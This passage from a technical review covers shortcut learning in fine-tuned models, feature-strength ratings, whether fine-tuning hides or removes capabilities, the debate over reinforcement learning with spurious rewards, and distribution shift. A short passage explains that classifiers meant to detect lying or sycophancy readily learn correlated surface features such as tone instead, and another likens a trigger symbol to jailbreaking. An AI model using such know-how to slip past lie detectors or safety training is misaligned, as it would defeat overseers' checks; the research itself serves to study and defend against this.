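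Unlike the grammar tests, the tests by Cruz and colleagues included prompts with only the target feature. In the rating task, more counterexamples also raised the reward on these prompts. In most other tasks, they did not, even where the model had stopped following the spurious feature. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to treat the three kinds of training prompt as separate cases. A rule that requires both features would produce the same failure.

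The researchers found similar trends with a larger GPT-2 and with a reward for toxicity instead of sentiment. They discarded runs in which the model earned little reward on prompts with neither feature, reasoning that developers would not use such a model either. The results therefore cover only runs in which training worked, and reinforcement learning fails more often than supervised training.

### Ratings from 1,326 contests

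Description length is measured separately for each feature, and both experiments covered only a few pairs. In 2026, a researcher ran a far larger comparison on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, using an AI research scaffold developed at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. The comparison covered 37 yes-or-no features of a passage, including its language and whether it was in capitals, had an emotional tone or contained a false claim. Of the 666 possible pairs, 663 could form a complete four-cell grid. For each of these pairs, the researcher trained a classifier on two diagonally opposite cells and tested it on the other two, then repeated this with the correlation reversed, for 1,326 contests in all.

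In one test, the model could sort passages by whether they were code or by whether they were in Spanish. After fine-tuning on Spanish code and English prose, it sorted the held-out passages by language.

The outcome of a contest is a margin. On each held-out cell, the two features point to different answers, and the model's log-odds show how strongly it prefers one answer over the other. The margin of feature A over feature B is the average of the log-odds in A's favour over the two cells. A margin of 5 in natural-log units (nats) means odds of about 148 to 1. The study then gives every feature a strength S, chosen by least squares so that

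margin of A over B ≈ S_A − S_B.

Elo ratings in chess work similarly. Each player has one number, and the expected result of a game depends on the difference between the two players' numbers. For example, with invented strengths of 10 for Spanish, 4 for code and −3 for lying, Spanish should beat code by 6 nats, code should beat lying by 7, and Spanish should beat lying by 13. Only differences matter, so 36 free numbers have to account for the margins of all 663 pairs.

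To test the formula, the researcher removed one pair at a time, estimated the strengths from the rest and predicted the missing margin. The same test was run on linear probes of the model before fine-tuning:

| | Fine-tuned model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| **Fit to the held-out margins (1 is perfect)** | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| **Winner predicted correctly** | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| **If A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C** | 98.4% | 99.7% |

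If the winners were random, the last two rows would be about 50%. Superficial differences between the passages explain little of the result. Passage length predicted the winner 53% of the time and topic 50%, while a predictor using only word counts reached about 67%.

Leetspeak (spelling with digits in place of letters) and language were among the strongest features, and both affect nearly every word of a passage. Lying, sycophancy, harmful advice and references to being an AI were among the weakest. If a developer trains a lie detector on lies that are all written in an emotional tone, it will probably learn to recognise the tone instead. One classifier trained on such a correlation was given a passage about ocean tides in which every sentence was false but the tone was flat, and it classified the passage as unemotional with a margin of 5.6 nats.

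Making the weaker feature more blatant, for instance by turning every sentence into an obvious lie, moved the fine-tuned model toward it by 3.7 nats on average. That was enough to change which feature the model used in 58% of near-ties, but not when the margin was wide. All the safety-related features were stronger in a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. Harmful advice gained a lot and the others gained less, so lying and sycophancy remained weak.

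### Where a single strength fails

Reversing the correlation between two features usually didn't change which one the fine-tuned model learned, as would be expected if each feature had a fixed strength, but there were clear exceptions. When the researcher paired confident writing with a happy mood and hedged writing with a sad one, the model learned mood. When the moods were swapped, it learned confidence. Reversing the correlation between sycophancy and hedging also changed which one the model learned. Most of the exceptions involved features that the model represents in similar ways, but not every similar pair behaved like this, and the researcher found no rule that separates those that did from those that didn't.

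The reversals almost never happened with probes, and a short calculation shows why. Let a be the vector by which feature A shifts a model's average activations, and b the vector for feature B. Relative to the midpoint, passages with both features lie at (a + b)/2 on average, and passages with neither at −(a + b)/2. A strongly regularised linear probe that learns to separate these groups points roughly along a + b. A held-out passage with A but not B lies at (a − b)/2, so its score is

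(a + b) · (a − b)/2 = (|a|² − |b|²)/2.

The terms that mix a and b cancel, which leaves one number for A minus one for B, as in the rating formula. If A shifts the activations by 3 units and B by 2, the score is 2.5 and the probe uses A. Reversing the correlation changes the probe's direction to a − b and puts the held-out passages at ±(a + b)/2, so the score stays the same. The calculation assumes that the shifts add up, which is only approximately true. Fine-tuning can also change the activations themselves, so the mixed terms may not cancel.

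Close contests between features are also hard to predict because the outcome can vary between runs. When two features had similar strengths, about 40% of the fine-tuning runs produced a model that used neither and gave the same answer to almost every passage. Repeating the training on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model used. A rating can indicate that a contest will be close, but it can't predict the outcome of a particular run.

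The study also found that, for both fine-tuning and probes, the number of counterexamples mattered, not their share of the data. Lovering and colleagues could not separate the two effects because they kept the training set size fixed in each experiment. A rate of 0.1% meant 200 counterexamples in their artificial task but only two in their grammar tasks, so the rate required in one dataset may not apply to a dataset of another size.

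In another test, the researcher added a third cell of the grid to the training data, labelled by the weaker feature. A model trained on Spanish code, English prose and Spanish prose, for example, can still learn to require both code and Spanish. The third cell moved nearly every pair towards the intended feature, by 10 to 20 nats, but the model handled the fourth cell correctly in only 69% of cases. It failed systematically when the difference in strength was above about 12.7 nats, mostly when the intended feature was a safety-related behaviour such as lying. Counterexamples of one kind can therefore stop a model from following the spurious feature without teaching it to follow the target alone, which agrees with the mixed results of Cruz and colleagues on target-only prompts.

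The researcher designed the experiments and wrote the report, but AI systems ran most of the experiments, sometimes misunderstanding their instructions, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. Language models also wrote most of the passages and checked their labels. The researcher only spot-checked them and considers this the most likely source of error. The researcher puts the probability that the overall story is right at around 80%, but thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong. The broad ranking seems more reliable than the individual numbers, since it recurred with different answer labels, prompt formats and models.

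### Decodable features that do less harm

A feature can be easy to decode without dominating a model's predictions. *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (Singh, 2026) compared two artificial shortcuts in SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. One put negative sentences in capitals and positive ones in lower case. The other began positive sentences with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". Singh fine-tuned the small models Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B with the shortcut in up to 99% of the training examples, then tested them on sentences without it.

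At 99%, the capitals reduced Llama's accuracy from 93.2% to 49.0% and Gemma's from 91.8% to 60.2%. The speaker labels did less damage. Gemma still scored 84.2% with them, even though probes could easily decode them from its activations. Singh proposes that the damage depends on whether the model represents the shortcut and the task in similar directions. Singh measures this similarity as |cos(w_c, w_s)|, where w_c and w_s are the weight vectors of linear probes for the correct label and the shortcut. The value is 0 when the directions are unrelated and 1 when they coincide. In a separate set of runs, the value after training was 0.28 for capitals and 0.007 for speaker labels in Llama, and 0.23 and 0.009 in Gemma.

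Part of the difference has a simpler explanation. The widely used version of SST-2 is already in lower case, so test sentences without the shortcut look like positive training examples. A model that relies on capitalisation would classify nearly all of them as positive and score about 50%, which is close to Llama's result. But sentences without a speaker label contain no misleading cue, so a model that relies on the labels when they are present can still fall back on sentiment. Adding the wrong speaker label to each test sentence would make the comparison fairer.

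The figures also come from a single random seed. In the separate runs, with 10,000 training sentences and the same 99% shortcut, Llama scored 69.6% instead of 49.0%, while Gemma's score barely changed. The alignment of probe directions may still be useful, but Singh did not measure description length, so the experiment doesn't show that alignment predicts damage better.

### Model, probe or training method

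The experiments suggest that extractability depends on the pretrained model, on where and how researchers measure it, and to a lesser extent on the training method. Researchers often describe it as a property of the pretrained model alone.

Which feature is used depends partly on the model. Cruz and colleagues also tested the four artificial target features on a small transformer, using sequences of digits. For "first equals last", the ratio of description lengths was 0.29, compared with 0.001 in the recurrent network of Lovering and colleagues. The architecture is not the only difference, since the transformer's data had only 10 symbols instead of 50,000, but no fixed property of "first equals last" could produce both numbers. *UNMASK* found a smaller difference between BERT and a second classifier, both fine-tuned on MNLI. Intervening on word overlap lowered the probability of "entailment"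 by 11 to 15 percentage points on average, and both models relied on six of the ten features it identified. Another three, all associated with contradiction, affected only BERT.

Feature rankings differ only modestly among recent language models. In the feature-strength study, the probe ranking for Qwen3-1.7B correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with the rankings for four other models from three model families, with up to 32 billion parameters. For fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.82 to 0.92. A developer could therefore get a rough ranking from a small model before fine-tuning a large one. However, the safety-related features were stronger at 27 billion parameters, which shows that the strength of some features changes with scale.

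The choice of probe makes more difference. Across the 37 features, probe strength and fine-tuning strength correlated at only 0.63, even in the same model, partly because the main probe used activations averaged over the whole passage. A single odd string such as "xq7#Kp2v" hardly changes that average, but a fine-tuned model can attend to it directly. The size of a feature's effect on the activations at the final token, where the model is about to answer, correlated with fine-tuning strength at 0.85. Probe results also depend on the layer. The language feature was strong in the early and late layers but much weaker in the middle ones, so researchers who probed different layers could disagree about whether it is an easy feature.

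This adds to an older concern about probes. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues note in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* that the usual practice of training a classifier to measure what a representation contains has been extensively criticised and has led to paradoxical results. For predicting fine-tuning, the full-model description length of Lovering and colleagues avoids part of this problem because the classifier it measures learns in the same way as the model whose behaviour it is meant to predict.

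The training objective seems to matter least, at least when one feature is clearly stronger than the other. For such features, the feature-strength study found that models used the same one after ordinary fine-tuning as after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The ranking of features also held when a model learned a behaviour instead of labels. In a model trained to write cheerfully for one class of passage and gloomily for the other, tone followed the same feature that a classifier would have used. However, probes and fine-tuning agreed less when there were six correlated features instead of two, and real datasets often contain many correlated features.

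Preference training can also introduce spurious features, because the preferred answers may share an irrelevant property. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a question-answering dataset in which 90% of the correct answers contain an unnecessary date. A model trained on this data might then add dates to answers that don't need them. The paper compares supervised fine-tuning with DPO and another preference method on several artificial tasks, and finds that a stronger spurious correlation often, but not always, makes models worse. It does not measure how extractable the features were, so it can't show whether extractability explains the exceptions.

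All these measures require passages that have one feature without the other. To compute the description length of code separately from that of Spanish, a developer needs some Spanish prose or English code, and to test a contest between them she needs both. If she has only Spanish code and English prose, she can do neither. She could ask a language model to write the missing passages, as the feature-strength study did, but only if she already suspects that language is a problem. The ratings partly avoid this problem, because she could estimate the strength of code from contests with features that are easy to vary, such as capital letters, and look up the strength of Spanish from earlier contests. If Spanish is rated much higher than code, a model trained on her data will probably learn the wrong feature.

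## What fine-tuning does to strongly and weakly relevant capabilities

A model that learns a shortcut may change very little inside. Fine-tuning could add a small step on top of an existing capability, overwrite that capability, or build a new one beside it. In experiments from 2023, Jain and colleagues tried to distinguish these outcomes using models small enough to examine in detail. A dispute over reinforcement learning has since raised the same issue for much larger models.

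### Learning to count b's

For the main experiments, Jain and colleagues trained transformers with about 3 million parameters on strings of a's, b's and c's generated from an artificial grammar, a set of rules that expand symbols into longer strings. The models learned five kinds of task, including counting how often a given letter occurs in the last 40 positions. Depending on the model, 0.1%, 10% or 30% of the counting requests were for b, and most of the others were for a.

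They then fine-tuned each model for 10,000 steps to count only b's. The share of fine-tuning strings with exactly one more b than a was 0%, 50%, 80% or 100%, and a model could get those strings right by counting a's and adding one. They used two learning rates, which they describe as a tenth and a hundredth of the average pretraining rate and list in an appendix as 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶.

Each model then faced two tests, one in which every string followed the pattern and one in which none did. The shortcut is always wrong in the second test. The table shows how well the pretrained models counted b's, and how well they did on strings without the pattern after fine-tuning at the higher rate:

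| Share of pretraining requests about b | Before fine-tuning | 0% patterned | 50% patterned | 80% patterned | 100% patterned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1%** | 27.1% | 99.8% | 98.1% | 85.7% | 0% |
| **10%** | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 3.6% |
| **30%** | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 19.6% |

The model that had rarely seen requests about b learned the shortcut first and the real task later. With 80% of the strings patterned, it scored 98.4% on patterned strings and 6.1% on the others after 1,000 steps. By 10,000 steps, its score on strings without the pattern had risen to 85.7%. At the lower learning rate, it still scored only 8.9% on those strings after 10,000 steps. In the two-feature calculation, the counterexamples also slowly reverse an early preference for the spurious feature.

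Jain and colleagues conclude that a model avoids the spurious correlation if it saw enough of the target task in pretraining. The last column of the table shows that this holds only when the correlation is imperfect. Two of the models could already count b's almost perfectly, but they mostly lost the ability when every fine-tuning string followed the pattern. They kept more of it at the lower learning rate, with accuracies of 30.5% and 73.9%. So even when a capability is strongly relevant, fine-tuning may not use it or preserve it.

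It is not obvious why training would replace a method that already worked. One possible reason is that the researchers inserted extra b's to create the pattern, which made the strings slightly unusual. The model with 10% of requests about b scored only 94.2% on patterned strings after 1,000 steps at the lower rate. Its remaining errors would have produced a gradient, and using the shortcut was one way to remove those errors.

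### Frequency as a stand-in for relevance

Jain and colleagues treat a capability as strongly relevant when b has a high pretraining frequency and as only weakly relevant when the frequency is low. Frequency is convenient to vary, but it doesn't match the formal definition exactly. When 10% of requests were about b, a model counted b's with 99.9% accuracy after 200,000 pretraining steps but only 15.8% after 50,000. Only the model pretrained for longer had a strongly relevant capability, even though the frequency was the same.

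Every model could also count a's, and this ability was equally useful for the new task whatever the frequency of b. The frequency affected only whether the model had a better alternative.

### Models compiled from a program

Jain and colleagues also used Tracr, a tool that translates a short program into transformer weights, because a trained model may contain computations that nobody intended. Their first program counted a's but could not count b's. Before fine-tuning, they added a little random noise to the weights, because compiled weights are mostly zeros and make training unstable.

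A second program sorted the letters of a string and returned the fifth largest. Fine-tuning then trained the model to return the letter at a different rank. In the patterned version of this task, the new target was always a fixed distance in the alphabet from the fifth-largest letter, so a model could find that letter and shift it. A better solution was to keep the sorting step and read from another position in the sorted list.

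The accuracies below are for strings without the pattern, after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning:

| Learning rate | Counting, 0% patterned | Counting, 100% patterned | Ranking, 0% patterned | Ranking, 100% patterned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10⁻¹** | 100% | 0.7% | 99.3% | 37.8% |
| **10⁻²** | 98.8% | 0.2% | 52.6% | 14.4% |
| **10⁻³** | 27.2% | 2.2% | 28.5% | 14.0% |
| **10⁻⁴** | 28.7% | 0.2% | 91.1% | 88.6% |

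In the counting task, the model learned the shortcut at the two lower rates but did not learn to count b's. When trained on fully patterned data at these rates, it reached 94.3% and 98.3% accuracy on patterned strings. Adding one to an existing count takes a much smaller change in the weights than building a new counter.

Maps of the model's attention, showing the letters it draws information from, support this account. The compiled model attended only to a's. After fine-tuning at 10⁻² without the pattern, it attended to b's as well, but after fine-tuning with the pattern, it still attended to a's and ignored b's.

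The ranking task gives the clearest example of a strongly relevant capability. At the lowest learning rate, fine-tuning left the sorting step intact and changed only which position the model read. Accuracy reached 88.6%, even though every training string also fitted the shortcut. Rates of 10⁻² and 10⁻³ damaged the sorting step without teaching the model a good replacement. A rate of 10⁻¹ also damaged it, but the model relearned the task when the training data did not fit the shortcut. A low learning rate helped when the model needed only a small change to do the task correctly, but made the shortcut more likely when it needed a larger one.

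### Finding and removing the wrapper

If a fine-tuned model only adds one to its old count, removing the added step should bring the old answers back. After fine-tuning on patterned strings at the higher rate, the grammar model that had rarely seen b scored 17.5% at counting a's on strings without the pattern, down from 100%. To look for the wrapper, Jain and colleagues estimated how much the loss on the old task would fall if they deleted each part of the model. Setting a weight w to zero changes the loss L by about

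−w · ∂L/∂w

so the best candidates for deletion are those with the largest value of w · ∂L/∂w. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2, for example, should reduce the loss by about 0.1 when deleted. In the grammar models, they deleted whole neurons, meaning rows of a weight matrix.

Deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a's and lowered accuracy on the fine-tuning task. In the compiled counting model, deleting a single weight raised accuracy on the old task by more than 60 percentage points, but only after fine-tuning on patterned data. The model still gave a range of answers after the deletion, so it had not started to repeat one common count.

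The search for neurons to delete used the correct answers to the old task, so it may have contributed to the recovery. Still, a model of this size has roughly 10,000 such neurons, and deleting 15 of them seems unlikely to create a counter. The result is good evidence that the old computation survived in these models and that a small addition was hiding it.

Jain and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the number of a's, using only the activations at the position where the model outputs its answer. In most cases, the probes recovered the count about as well from the fine-tuned models as from the pretrained model.

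This result is less informative for models that had learned the shortcut. A model that answers with the number of a's plus one must represent the number of a's, so a probe should be able to find it. More surprisingly, probes could often still read the number of a's after fine-tuning on data without the pattern, when the model had learned to count b's directly. They did noticeably worse only when the higher learning rate was combined with a low pretraining frequency of b. In that case, fine-tuning had damaged the old capability, or at least made it harder to decode.

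### Reverse fine-tuning

Probes and deletions examine a model outside its normal use. Jain and colleagues added a behavioural test called reverse fine-tuning. They trained the fine-tuned model on its original task again and recorded how quickly the old skill returned. If the skill had survived, relearning it should take fewer steps than learning it for the first time.

A control model was trained to count b's from the start and then fine-tuned to count a's, which it had never done. It reached perfect accuracy only at the higher learning rate, after about 4,500 steps. Models with a strongly relevant capability took between 100 and 1,000 steps to recover, while those with only a weakly relevant one took about 3,000.

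The first comparison is convincing because the fastest models recovered about 45 times as quickly as the control learned. The second is weaker, since a third fewer steps could mean either that the old counter survived under a wrapper or that fine-tuning destroyed part of it. The pruning results favour a surviving counter at the lower learning rate, while the drop in probe accuracy suggests some damage at the higher one.

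In the compiled models, recovery depended on the learning rate used for fine-tuning. Retraining at a rate of 10⁻⁴ was enough to revive the ability to count a's after fine-tuning at 10⁻², but the ability did not return after fine-tuning at 10⁻¹. The general finding that fine-tuning leaves capabilities intact applies at the low learning rates common in practice, but not in every training run.

Jain and colleagues also tried to remove the skill deliberately. They trained models to answer requests for the number of a's with the number of b's, so the correct answer to the old task was always wrong in training. These models recovered the skill about as quickly as models given ordinary fine-tuning, and probes could still detect the number of a's.

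In another experiment, the pretraining data used three symbols for the instruction to count. Two appeared only in requests about a, and fine-tuning on b's used the third. Afterwards, the model failed to count a's when a request contained the third symbol, but it still counted them perfectly with either of the other two, provided b had been common enough in pretraining. Jain and colleagues compare this to jailbreaking, in which a user words a prompt so that a chatbot does something its developer trained it to refuse.

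### Removing plot twists from a story model

Counting letters is a long way from writing prose. For a more realistic test, Jain and colleagues trained 91-million-parameter language models on TinyStories-Instruct, a collection of children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written. Labels in the collection tell the model which features a story should have, such as dialogue, foreshadowing or a twist. The researchers then tried to remove the ability to write twists in three ways:

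- **Filtering:** they fine-tuned the model on stories without twists.
- **Filtering and randomisation:** they also added the instruction "Twist" to some of these stories, so that the model learned to ignore it.
- **Filtering and mix-and-match:** they replaced the instruction "Foreshadowing" with "Twist", so that the model learned to respond to it with a different feature.

The control model had never seen a story with a twist in pretraining. All the models then trained on stories with twists, and a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 classifier, with 92% accuracy on held-out stories, estimated how many of their stories contained one. At the higher learning rate, the results were:

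| Method of removal | At the start | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Filtering** | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| **Filtering and randomisation** | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| **Filtering and mix-and-match** | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| **Control, no twists in pretraining** | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The randomised model and the control both started with twists in 12% of their stories, but after 30 steps the randomised model wrote them nearly twice as often as the control. The exact percentages deserve little weight because almost all are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests samples of only 16 stories. The fall from 88% to 50% in the third row is probably noise.

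The loss on stories with twists is a steadier measure. In the models that could once write twists, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control never reached. Probes could still detect twists from the activations of the fine-tuned models, with only a small drop in accuracy. Simple filtering hadn't removed the behaviour in the first place, since the model trained that way still put a twist in 44% of its stories at the start.

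Jain and colleagues cite papers from about the same time by Kotha and colleagues and by Prakash and colleagues as further support in other settings. Fine-tuning can also create new capabilities while old ones survive, and neither these papers nor the story experiment rules this out. The compiled counting model had no way to count b's, but after fine-tuning at 10⁻² without the pattern, it counted them with 98.8% accuracy.

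### Reinforcement learning and the base model's range

For large language models, the argument has centred on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program sets the reward, usually by checking the model's answer to a mathematics problem or running its code. Developers have used RLVR to produce models that reason at length before answering, and many researchers assumed that it taught models new ways of reasoning.

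*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by comparing models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems with images. It measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the success rate of an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points higher than that of its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

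Both results can hold at once. Suppose the original model solves one problem in 5% of attempts and another in 2%, and training raises the first rate to 80% but lowers the second to zero.

| | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 3.5% | 99.7% |
| **After training** | 40% | 50% |

After training, the model is much more likely to solve a problem in one attempt, but it solves fewer of the problems when given many attempts. Yue and colleagues observed a similar shift during training. Average single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

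When k is high, a model can also succeed by luck. Answers to problems in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the models' written solutions to the hardest problems. Among the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the original model answered 25 correctly at least once and produced at least one valid solution for 24 of those. The trained model also answered 25 correctly at least once, and produced at least one valid solution for 23. Lucky guesses therefore do not explain the result on GSM8K, although the checks cover few problems.

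They also used perplexity to measure how well the original model predicted the trained model's solutions. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean probability per token, so a perplexity of 2 means that the model gave each token a typical probability of one half. The trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the original model, comparable to that of the solutions the original model was most likely to write. This test used only two problems, with 16 solutions from each model.

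Yue and colleagues conclude that the RLVR methods they studied made existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. In contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning fine-tuned on that stronger model's solutions, solved more problems than its original version at every number of attempts they tested. The difference makes sense because RLVR can only reward what the model itself produces, and distillation supplies text that the model would rarely have written.

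Some training choices did not explain the gap. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results, and making the trained model's outputs more varied did not close it. Training with 32 solutions per problem instead of 8 helped slightly. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would eventually take a model past its original range.

### Gains from random rewards

An even stranger result suggested that RLVR draws on existing abilities. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced the correct rewards with rewards that had little or nothing to do with the right answer. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight mathematics model, on the benchmark MATH-500:

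| Reward during training | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 |
| Most common of the model's own answers | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random, with a 50% chance of reward | 21.4 |
| Answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

The model could not have learned mathematics from random rewards, because they contain no information about it. The same rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models and sometimes made them worse, so the effect must depend on something in Qwen.

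Shao and colleagues identified one candidate, which they call code reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math often solves a problem by writing Python code, even though it cannot run the code. Before training, its accuracy was 60.9% on solutions with code and 28.0% on those without. Training with spurious rewards increased the share of solutions with code from 65% to over 90%.

This change can account for only part of the gain. If each style kept its original accuracy, increasing the share of solutions that use code from 65% to 90% would raise overall accuracy from 49.4% to 57.6%, about 8 points. Even if every solution used code, accuracy would rise by 11.5 points, whereas random rewards produced a 21.4-point gain. Something else must also have improved, such as the quality of the code or the way the model presented its answers.

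It also needs explaining how random rewards could push a model in any consistent direction. A later version of the paper by Shao and colleagues attributes this to clipping, a common safeguard that limits how far one round of training can move the model. Let r be a token's new probability divided by its old one, and A the advantage, which is positive if the solution earned more than the average reward. The training objective for each token is

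min(r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

where the clip function keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, training stops pushing a token up once its probability has risen by 20%, and stops pushing it down once it has fallen by 20%. A token with a probability of 2% meets these limits at 2.4% and 1.6%. A token that starts at 85% meets the lower limit at 68%, but it can never meet the upper one, because that would be 102%. Random pushes up and down no longer cancel for such tokens, so whatever the model already did most often becomes more common.

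### Memorised answers and weak baselines

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a simpler explanation, that Qwen had seen the test problems in pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set of problems from after Qwen's release, neither model completed any problem exactly.

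Next, Wu and colleagues generated long arithmetic expressions that Qwen could not have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved its accuracy on these beyond its previous best. Random rewards made training unstable without a reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly made the model worse. Wu and colleagues conclude that spurious rewards had only helped Qwen retrieve memorised answers.

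The evidence of contamination is strong, but the arithmetic test doesn't fully support the conclusion. Competition problems require many skills that long calculations don't, and random rewards might bring out some of those skills. Results on AIME 2025, which is more recent than the models' training data, suggest that any such effect is small. Shao and colleagues report changes of −0.4 to +4.5 percentage points on that test for rewards other than the correct one. The test has 30 problems, so 4.5 points is little more than one problem.

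Some of the measured gain also comes from the prompt format. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's original model scored much worse when they put the problems in the official chat format, and much of the apparent improvement from RLVR only brought it back to what it could already score without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue more generally that a claim of better reasoning should at least require the trained model to beat the original model with a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no training.

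Later papers have not settled on one explanation. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) develops the memorisation account by looking for a switch from reasoning to retrieval in Qwen's layers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's outputs are. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on meaningless sequences of tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the sequences came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, so the prompt alone can elicit behaviour that random updates then reinforce. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the debate and considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

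These disagreements are about what random rewards bring out, which could be a style of reasoning, a set of memorised answers or the ability to follow a format. In each case, the model already had it before fine-tuning. Memorised answers are almost literally a weakly relevant capability, since they work on one benchmark and fail on new problems.

### What would count as a new capability

Whether correct rewards can do more depends partly on the problems. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tested this in a controlled setting where the researchers knew the model's pretraining data. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 by up to 42% when the problems were slightly harder than those in pretraining. The gain disappeared when pretraining already covered the problems, which left no room for improvement, or when the problems were far too hard,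 presumably because the model produced too few correct solutions to reward.

This result conflicts with a general claim that reinforcement learning cannot extend a model's range, but not with Yue and colleagues' narrower finding about the models they tested. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that a suitable curriculum can take a model beyond its original range. Shao and colleagues limit their interpretation to training on the scale of open-source projects.

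The two sides of the dispute often use the same word for different things:

| Account | A capability is new if |
|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | a readout could not find it in the pretrained model on the stated domain |
| Yue and colleagues, by attempts | the trained model solves problems that the original does not solve in a realistic number of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024 |
| Yue and colleagues, by perplexity | the original model would have found the trained model's solutions improbable |
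| Wu and colleagues | the trained model exceeds the original's best performance on problems it cannot have memorised |
| *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* | pass@128 rises on problems beyond the known range of the pretraining data |

The two tests that Yue and colleagues used, pass@k and perplexity, can disagree. Suppose a solution takes 100 steps, and the original model gets each step right with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. It completes the solution about once in 38,000 attempts, so its pass@256 is 0.7%. If training raises the probability of each step to 99%, the model succeeds in 37% of single attempts. The ability to solve the problem is then new according to pass@256 but not according to perplexity, because the original model already gave each correct step a high probability, for a perplexity of about 1.1 if each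 step is one token.

A readout could give yet another answer. If the original model represented which step was right at every point but sometimes chose a different one, it would already have had the capability under Jain and colleagues' definition, and training would have made its use of a strongly relevant capability more reliable. Either way, the change from one success in 38,000 to more than one in three matters a great deal to someone who needs the problem solved.

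## What happens when the distribution changes

Once a fine-tuned model is in use, its inputs can differ from its training data in several ways, and a shortcut matters more in some cases than in others. Let P be the distribution that supplied the training examples and Q the distribution of later inputs. As before, x is an input, y its correct label, t the target feature and s a spurious one. Researchers distinguish three kinds of change:

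- **Input shift**, usually called covariate shift: Q(x) ≠ P(x), but Q(y | x) = P(y | x). Some inputs become more common and others rarer, but each keeps its correct label.
- **Correlation shift:** Q(y | s) ≠ P(y | s), but Q(y | t) = P(y | t). The spurious feature no longer predicts the label as well as it did, while the target feature still does.
- **Missing support:** Q(x) > 0 for some x with P(x) = 0. Inputs arrive of a kind that the training data could never have contained.

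An input shift changes a model's average error even if its error on each kind of input stays the same. Suppose a classifier gets 2% of short reviews wrong and 10% of long ones. Its overall error is 3.6% when a fifth of the reviews are long and 8.4% when four fifths are.

A correlation shift can do far more damage. If s agrees with the label on a share ρ of the inputs, a model that follows only s has an accuracy of exactly ρ. With an agreement of 90%, it scores 90% on an ordinary test set. When the agreement falls to 10%, so does its score. A model that uses both features has an accuracy of

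ρa + (1 − ρ)b

where a is its accuracy on inputs where s agrees with the label and b its accuracy on the others. With a = 98% and b = 40%, accuracy falls from 92.2% to 45.8%. On the ordinary test set, this model scores only about two points better than the pure shortcut and about eight points worse than a perfect one.

The three kinds of shift overlap. In the example of Spanish code and English prose, the content of a passage determines the right label, so a correlation shift changes only how common each combination of language and content is, which makes it an input shift too. It has the same effect as a change in the rule only for a model that detects just the language, because the share of Spanish passages that are code falls from 90% to 10%.

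### Importance weights and empty cells

A developer who knows how the inputs will change can weight her training examples to imitate the new distribution. The importance weight of an input is w(x) = Q(x)/P(x), and for any loss

E_Q[loss(x)] = E_P[w(x) · loss(x)].

Weighting the training examples works if the labelling rule stays the same and every input that can occur in use (Q) can also occur in training (P). Mohri's *Advanced Machine Learning* uses the term "sample bias correction" for problems where the labelling rule stays the same and every kind of training input can also occur in use. Such problems can still include inputs in use that never occur in training, and weights cannot correct for those.

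Suppose that 90% of the training passages are Spanish code or English prose, and that the four cells will be equally common in use:

| | Share in training | Share in use | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spanish code** | 45% | 25% | 0.56 |
| **English prose** | 45% | 25% | 0.56 |
| **Spanish prose** | 5% | 25% | 5 |
| **English code** | 5% | 25% | 5 |

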